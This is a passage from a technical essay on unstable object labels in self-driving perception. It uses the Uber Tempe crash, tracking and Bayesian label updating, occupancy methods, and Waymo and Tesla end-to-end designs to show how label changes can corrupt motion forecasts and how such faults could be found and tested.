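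Smoothing can make a driving log look steadier by delaying new detections. *WASABI* (2026), which stabilises a car's map of the lanes around it, reduced the rate of changes in lane-boundary labels by 30 percent. It also withholds a new lane until it has matched that lane three times in a row. A similar rule for pedestrians would make the log look steadier and might remove some false alarms, but the planner would receive each detection slightly later. A developer who measured only the smoothed output would not see this delay.

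The developer should measure both the detector's raw output, which shows whether the detector has a weakness, and what the planner receives, which shows how much of that weakness could affect the car's driving. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a good tracker will hide instability in the detector that feeds it.

Camera movement can also look like instability. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) compares the labels a program gave the same pixel in consecutive drone images. The label changed for 30 percent of pixels before correcting for the drone's movement and 26 percent after. Cars also move, which is one reason to count changes by track rather than by pixel.

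### Tesla's data-collection triggers

A company with cars on the road can run checks like these on its whole fleet and upload only the moments that trigger them. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's chief AI scientist, described the company's camera-only approach at a computer-vision conference in June 2021 (TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar*, 2021). According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla's fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers to find scenes that might be useful as training data.

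Flickering detections are reportedly among the 221 triggers, but this is unconfirmed. Including them would make sense, because such scenes are good training material. In 2020 tests, Kang and colleagues retrained a detector on 1,000 automatically corrected frames, 750 of them flagged for flicker. Its accuracy score on street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

Even if Tesla did collect flickering detections, this would show only that it considered them useful for training, not that it had linked them to crashes or that anyone had reviewed them as safety incidents.

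### Why most label changes are false warnings

Most label changes probably happen to objects that are far away, partly hidden or far from the car's route. Wang and colleagues found that stability falls with distance, and a car on a city street can have dozens of distant objects in view. If dangerous cases are rare, even a good alarm will mostly flag harmless ones.

Suppose a fleet tracks one million objects in a week, and for 100 of them a label change ruins the forecast of someone the car could hit. The developer flags every track with more than one label change per second. This catches 90 of the 100 dangerous tracks, but it also flags 5 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 49,995. The share of flags that are dangerous is

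90 / (90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.18 percent

or about 1 in 560. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 4,000 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would help, but about 98 of every 100 flags would still be harmless.

These numbers are hypothetical, but the problem doesn't depend on their exact values. In this example, a flagged object is about 18 times more likely to be dangerous than the average object (90 percent divided by 5 percent). That is a strong signal, but still too weak when only one object in 10,000 is dangerous.

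The threshold is also poorly suited to catching the ten dangerous tracks it misses. If the software discards motion history, a single label change just before the last moment to brake can make a track dangerous. If that track were otherwise steady, its rate of label changes would be low and it would not be flagged.

### Finding the changes that matter

A better filter selects label changes that affected the forecast for an object the car might reach. Keeping only the changes that moved the predicted path into or out of the car's way would have missed the early label changes in Tempe, because the forecasts before and after them were all clear of the car.

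A log shows where each object went after the car made its forecast, so the filter can compare the forecast with the object's actual path. It first discards objects that couldn't have reached the car's planned route within, say, five seconds. It then keeps cases where the object entered the car's lane at about the time the car was due there, but the forecast made just after the label change placed the object elsewhere.

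In Tempe, this filter would have flagged the label change 4.2 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then about 18 feet from the median curb, based on the average walking speed worked out earlier, and the software predicted that she would stay there. She was 41.5 feet from the curb at impact, so the prediction was off by more than 23 feet.

Nobody gets hit on an ordinary drive, so the filter needs to include near misses. It could keep cases where the car and the person would have occupied the same place within two seconds of each other. If the operator braked, the developer should use the speed the software had planned before the takeover, because otherwise a successful intervention will make the case look safe.

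The table continues the hypothetical example. Suppose 1 in 20 of the harmless flagged objects was within the car's reach, and 1 in 25 of those had a forecast that was badly wrong for some other reason.

| Tracks remaining | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| More than one label change per second | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| Also within the car's reach | 88 | 2,500 | 3.4% |
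| Also on a conflicting path that the forecast missed | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Reviewing the remaining 180 cases would take about 15 hours. Checking every label change instead of applying the one-change-per-second threshold would add cases to review, but it could recover some of the ten that the threshold missed.

For each remaining case, the developer can rerun the forecast as if the label had not changed. If the new forecast is right, the label change caused the error. If it's still wrong, the fault is probably elsewhere, as with Uber's lane goals.

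### Whether instability predicts harm

The studies described here don't show that cars with less stable perception make more planning errors or have more collisions. Wang and colleagues provide the closest evidence, two examples from real driving data. In one, flickering boxes lead a tracker to match the wrong detections and calculate an abnormal speed. In the other, shaking boxes around a stationary vehicle lead to a forecast that it is about to merge into traffic. Both examples make the danger plausible, but the researchers did not measure how often such errors changed a car's driving.

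The precision figures for model assertions don't fill this gap either, because they count wrong detections, most of which may have been harmless. The Tempe crash became well known because someone died, and a single case can't show how often similar label changes passed without consequence.

A developer with a large set of logs could test the link directly by comparing forecasts made just after a label change with forecasts for objects whose labels stayed the same, matched by distance, speed and type of movement. If 5 percent of forecasts in the first group and 1 percent in the second came too late for normal braking, label changes would be associated with five times the risk of a late forecast.

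That still wouldn't prove that the label changes caused the late forecasts. Darkness or an unusual outline could make an object both hard to label and hard to predict. Separating these explanations would require replaying the logs with only one thing changed, as suggested earlier for the Tempe recording.

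## Keeping motion history when the label changes

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its path prediction software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and to include crossing midblock as a possible goal for a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the new software generated paths from all of an object's previous locations and from its possible goals, and those goals still depended on its label.

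In the published description, only pedestrians get the new crossing goal, so someone labeled a bicycle might still get the goal of following the lane. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed that goal against a longer motion history, or whether an object labeled "other", which had no goals under the old rules, could now get a path from its motion alone. If Elaine Herzberg's label had kept changing as it did that night, the outcome would have depended on both. Uber's September 2018 simulation doesn't resolve either question, because the newer software labeled her a pedestrian early on.

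### Why a designer might reset the history

The NTSB gives no reason for Uber's original rule, but a designer could have had two sensible ones.

A new label may mean a new object. If a box labeled "vehicle" is followed by one labeled "pedestrian" in almost the same place, someone may have gotten out of a parked car. Gautam, Meyer and colleagues point out in *SDVTracker* that tracking filters assume every observation in a track comes from the same object, and that a wrong match can spoil the speed estimate and the predicted path. Labels help avoid such matches. Ooi, Bilodeau and colleagues (2018) found in *Multiple Object Tracking in Urban Traffic Scenes with a Multiclass Object Detector* that using labels improved tracking, although the detector's labels were not always reliable.

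A new label may also call for a different motion model, because a pedestrian can step sideways and a car can't. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) gave each class its own settings for how much its motion varies and how far to trust its measurements, which substantially reduced identity switches on nuScenes. When a label changes, a tracker with separate models may need different quantities, such as a turning rate for a car, and restarting the motion estimate is the easiest thing to program. But every object has a position and a velocity, so the designer could carry those over and increase their uncertainty.

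Keeping the history risks merging two objects into one track. Suppose a woman gets out of a stopped car and walks into the road at 5.6 feet per second. If the tracker merges her with the car and calculates speed over the last second, then after 0.3 seconds of walking it estimates her speed at only 1.7 feet per second. A new track would have been more accurate within a few frames. Merging can also make the estimated speed too high and cause a false alarm, for example if a person standing at the curb is assigned the speed of a passing cyclist.

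A designer can reduce this risk by comparing size, position and movement before deciding whether a track continues. A two-foot-wide box that appears beside a six-foot-wide one is probably a new object. A box that stays the same size and keeps moving smoothly is probably the same object with a different label.

### Storing motion separately from the label

The simplest alternative to a reset is a track that stores motion and label in separate records. The tracker still matches new boxes to forecast positions, mainly by position, size and movement. It then updates the label without changing the position or speed.

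Gautam and colleagues describe a tracker whose state consists of position, velocity and the uncertainty of each, with no label. It runs three motion models at once (stationary, constant velocity and accelerating) and blends their results according to its confidence in each. A pedestrian walking at a steady pace fits the constant-velocity model whatever label the detector assigns her. If the detector misses an object, the tracker extrapolates its position for up to five frames, or half a second in the study's recordings.

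The tracker handles 100 objects in less than 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so saving computing time is not a good reason to discard history. The researchers tested it on a dataset called ATG4D, apparently named after Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which ran the Tempe car.

This would have preserved Herzberg's sideways speed, though that helps only if the path prediction uses it instead of a lane goal.

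### Updating the label with Bayes' rule

The software also doesn't have to replace one label with another. It can keep a probability for each type of object and revise them all with each report from the detector. By Bayes' rule,

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance of this report if the object is that type

and the software then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an object must be a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and that the detector reports each type at these invented rates:

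| True type | Reports "vehicle" | Reports "other" | Reports "bicycle" | Reports "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 80% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Bicycle | 15% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Pedestrian | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

The software starts with equal probabilities. A first report of "vehicle" raises the probability of a vehicle to 76 percent, with 14 percent for a bicycle and 10 percent for a pedestrian. The next report is "other", so the products are

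Vehicle: 0.762 × 0.15 = 0.114

Bicycle: 0.143 × 0.25 = 0.036

Pedestrian: 0.095 × 0.30 = 0.029

which rescale to 64, 20 and 16 percent. The table continues the example for someone walking away from the median curb, with a report every half second. The speed is the average since the first sighting.

| Time | Report | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian | Distance from curb | Speed, history kept | Speed, history reset |
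|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Vehicle | 76% | 14% | 10% | 10.0 ft | None yet | None yet |
| 0.5 s | Other | 64% | 20% | 16% | 12.9 ft | 5.8 ft/s | None |
| 1.0 s | Vehicle | 92% | 5% | 3% | 15.5 ft | 5.5 ft/s | None |
| 1.5 s | Bicycle | 46% | 45% | 10% | 18.4 ft | 5.6 ft/s | None |

After four reports, the software rates vehicle and bicycle almost equally likely and gives the correct label only a 10 percent chance, but its speed estimate is good. At 5.6 feet per second, the walker will reach the Tempe car's lane, 33.4 feet from the curb, in about 2.7 seconds. If the software reset the motion history at every label change, it would have no speed estimate.

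The movement is also evidence about the type. Suppose 2 percent of vehicles, 10 percent of bicycles and 50 percent of pedestrians would move straight across a lane in this way. Applying Bayes' rule again changes the probabilities to 9 percent for vehicle, 44 percent for bicycle and 47 percent for pedestrian. Pedestrian is now the most likely type, even though the detector never reported one.

The method can become far too confident. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026), which combines labels in a similar way to identify animals, assumes that observations are independent given the true class. Consecutive frames from a car often show the same outline in the same light, so the classifier tends to repeat the same mistake. In the example, each "vehicle" report favours a vehicle over a pedestrian by 8 to 1. Ten such reports in a row, covering one second, would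 make the odds about a billion to one if treated as independent.

Label changes appear to be a serious problem in real driving data. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that the most likely label changed for 2.1 percent of objects in 1,118 hours of driving recorded by Lyft. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown". Replacing each label with the most common one in a half-second window corrected only 1 to 3 percent of the cases, because the wrong labels usually lasted longer. The software was also overconfident, giving its chosen label an average probability above 90 percent even though labels changed.

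Smoothing the labels is a poor substitute for keeping an object's motion history. It can remove a brief flicker, but if the classifier labels an object a vehicle for two seconds, the smoothed label will probably also be "vehicle" for two seconds.

### Averaging over the possible labels

If the label is uncertain, the software can predict a path for each possible type and weight the paths by probability. Suppose that an object in this position has a 1 percent chance of entering the car's lane if it is a vehicle, 20 percent if it is a bicycle and 90 percent if it is a pedestrian. With the probabilities from the last row of the table, the overall chance is

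0.46 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.90 ≈ 0.18

Software that used only the most likely label, "vehicle", would estimate the chance at 1 percent. Adding evidence from the object's movement raises the estimate to about 51 percent. The car could slow gently at 18 percent and brake at 51 percent, well before the label stopped changing.

The software should average the risks but keep the paths separate. Averaging a path along the lane with a path across it gives a diagonal that neither a cyclist nor a pedestrian is likely to take.

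Ivanovic and colleagues train a network to do something similar. It receives the label probabilities alongside each object's position and speed, and uses the same unrestricted motion model for every object type. It made better forecasts when labels were uncertain, including on a new set of 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo. On the Lyft data it performed about as well as a version given only one label, as the researchers expected, because Lyft's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 and so added little to the single label.

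The same applies to position and speed. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that most forecasting methods used only the most likely values from perception and were often overconfident as a result.

### Tracking occupied space

A car can also predict a collision without knowing what it might hit. Occupancy methods divide the surroundings into small cells and then:

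1. Mark the cells that contain something solid.
2. Estimate how the contents of each cell are moving, by comparing recent frames.
3. Move the occupied cells forward in time.
4. Check whether any of them will overlap the car's route.

No step in this procedure uses a label, so a label change cannot erase an object's motion history. The procedure would have represented Herzberg as a patch of occupied cells moving sideways at about 5.6 feet per second.

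*Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers methods that estimate motion for every region of a scene, whatever it contains. *SelfOccFlow* (Timoneda, Herb and colleagues, 2026) separates moving from stationary space without training on human labels. *UniOcc* (2025) reports that adding each cell's motion to a forecasting network consistently improved its predictions, and the benefit appeared larger for moving objects such as vehicles and pedestrians.

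Labels still carry useful information. A child and a litter bin at the curb may both be stationary, but only the child is likely to run into the road. Occupancy cells also have no lasting identity, so it is harder to track someone who passes behind a van. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) describes object tracking and occupancy as complementary and combines them. A repair to Uber's software could use objects and goals for normal driving, and occupied cells as a check on anything moving toward the car's lane.

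### Testing a repair

The obvious test is to run the replay suggested earlier with only the reset rule changed. The results are valid only up to the point where the new software would have driven differently. If the new software would have braked four seconds before impact, the sensor data recorded after that moment comes from positions the car would never have reached.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a similar objection, that traffic in a replay cannot react to the car. Waymo has built a simulator, described in a 2026 post on its "World Model," that can start from a real event and continue with generated camera and lidar data, so a simulated car can brake and receive a new view. However, unstable labels can depend on small details of a dark outline, which generated images might omit.

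Developers also need to know whether the repair works for other people and other label changes. They could insert false label changes into recordings of pedestrians with steady labels, without changing the measured positions. The forecast for three seconds ahead should stay nearly the same. The inserted errors should last from one frame to several seconds, since the Lyft results suggest that long errors are common.

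The test set should also include real changes of object, such as a passenger stepping out of a taxi. A tracker that never starts a new track would pass every test with false label changes, but it would merge the passenger with the taxi.

Finally, developers have to count new false alarms. Uber told the NTSB that these had not increased, but it based this on slow driving on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which is a small sample of what a car might misinterpret at 45 mph.

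If the old software brakes falsely once every 1,000 miles and the new version does so twice as often, developers would need to drive roughly 24,000 miles with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Replaying the same recordings through both versions is more efficient, because reviewers need to check only the moments when just one version would brake.

### What current systems do

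Autoware, an open-source driving system, partly solves this problem by running its *multi_object_tracker*'s pedestrian and bicycle models at the same time, so that a track can switch between them. The tracker does the same for cars and large vehicles, which Autoware describes as hard to distinguish. Code published by CodeScene, a code-analysis service, suggests that the tracker also blends new label probabilities into the old ones.

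These measures might not have helped much in Tempe. A table in Autoware's default settings lists which labels can belong to the same track, apparently in three groups: unknown objects; cars, trucks, buses and trailers; and pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles. If so, Autoware could keep a track when "bicycle" became "pedestrian", but not when "vehicle" became "other" or "other" became "bicycle". By default, Autoware also estimates the speed of unknown objects but leaves it out of its output. The planner could therefore receive an unknown object without a speed, as Uber's did.

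A tracking package listed on ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, can run a separate tracker for each class. With that option on, a relabeled object goes to a different tracker and its old track gets no match, so the object loses its motion history even if no rule resets it.

Robotaxi companies publish less detail. Motional's *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025) describes a single learned model for tracking that still gives each object a lasting identity. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to produce both a list of objects and learned numerical descriptions of the scene, which carry more information than the list. Waymo trains the whole model together and uses a separate validation layer to check the car's planned path.

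Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in a talk that a single network takes in raw video and produces the car's next action (Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*). The network no longer detects vehicles or road boundaries as an explicit step in driving, though Tesla can train it to report them as extra outputs.

### Whether end-to-end driving removes the fault

An end-to-end network can't have Uber's exact fault if it has no labeling step and no rule that discards an object's history when its label changes. Elluswamy also argues that the interface between perception and planning can lose critical information, including how uncertain the system is. That fairly describes the Tempe crash, where the planner received "static" for a woman who was walking.

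In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) showed a driverless Tesla swerving around cyclists who had suddenly fallen into its path. He also described replaying a case in which an earlier version had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the newer software gave the pedestrian more room. These examples show the system can respond well to people in difficult situations, but Tesla chose them, and they don't show how often it fails.

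A network that assigns no labels can still change its interpretation of a scene. For a few frames, its activations might lead to the action suited to an empty road, and then to the action suited to a person crossing. In some poor-visibility crashes, Tesla's Full Self-Driving lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Some of these crashes may predate Tesla's end-to-end software, but they still make it risky to assume that the problem is gone.

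The instability would also be harder to find. Gautam and colleagues observe that systems that detect objects and forecast their motion in one step are often harder to debug, because engineers can see less of each object's history. Waymo warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end systems. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said such systems did not meet the company's safety standard. As Axios notes, Waymo benefits commercially if regulators and the public accept this argument, and the company has not published the comparison behind it.

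Elluswamy replies that an end-to-end system can still produce readable outputs. Engineers can have the same network generate a list of the objects it detects, a three-dimensional reconstruction or an explanation in words, and use these to trace the cause of a wrong action. These outputs could give an investigator more information than Uber's four labels did.

But a readable output isn't necessarily the reason for an action. The network might output a steady "pedestrian" label while the part that controls the brakes responds to something else. Explanations in words have a similar weakness. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Hint-AD* that earlier work mostly produced explanations that were not grounded in the driving system's intermediate outputs.

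Waymo's mixed design reduces this problem but does not remove it. Its object list can be logged and checked, but the learned descriptions also influence the car's path, so a stable list does not prove that the predictions were stable. The validation layer might still catch a bad path, but Waymo writes that the same model produces signals for that layer, which suggests that the layer could share some of the model's perception errors.

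End-to-end driving removes a rule like Uber's, but neither Waymo's posts nor Elluswamy's talks include a test of whether small changes in an object's appearance cause large changes in the planned path. Developers could test this without labels by slightly altering the lighting or a bicycle's outline in a recording, then comparing the network's planned braking and steering with those for the original, frame by frame.

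Crash investigators would need the original sensor data and the exact version of the network the car was running. With both, a company could rerun the network on the final seconds and recover the objects it detected in each frame, even if the car had not saved them. A newer version might label the object "pedestrian" in every frame of the same video, which would not show how the software in the crash had classified it.
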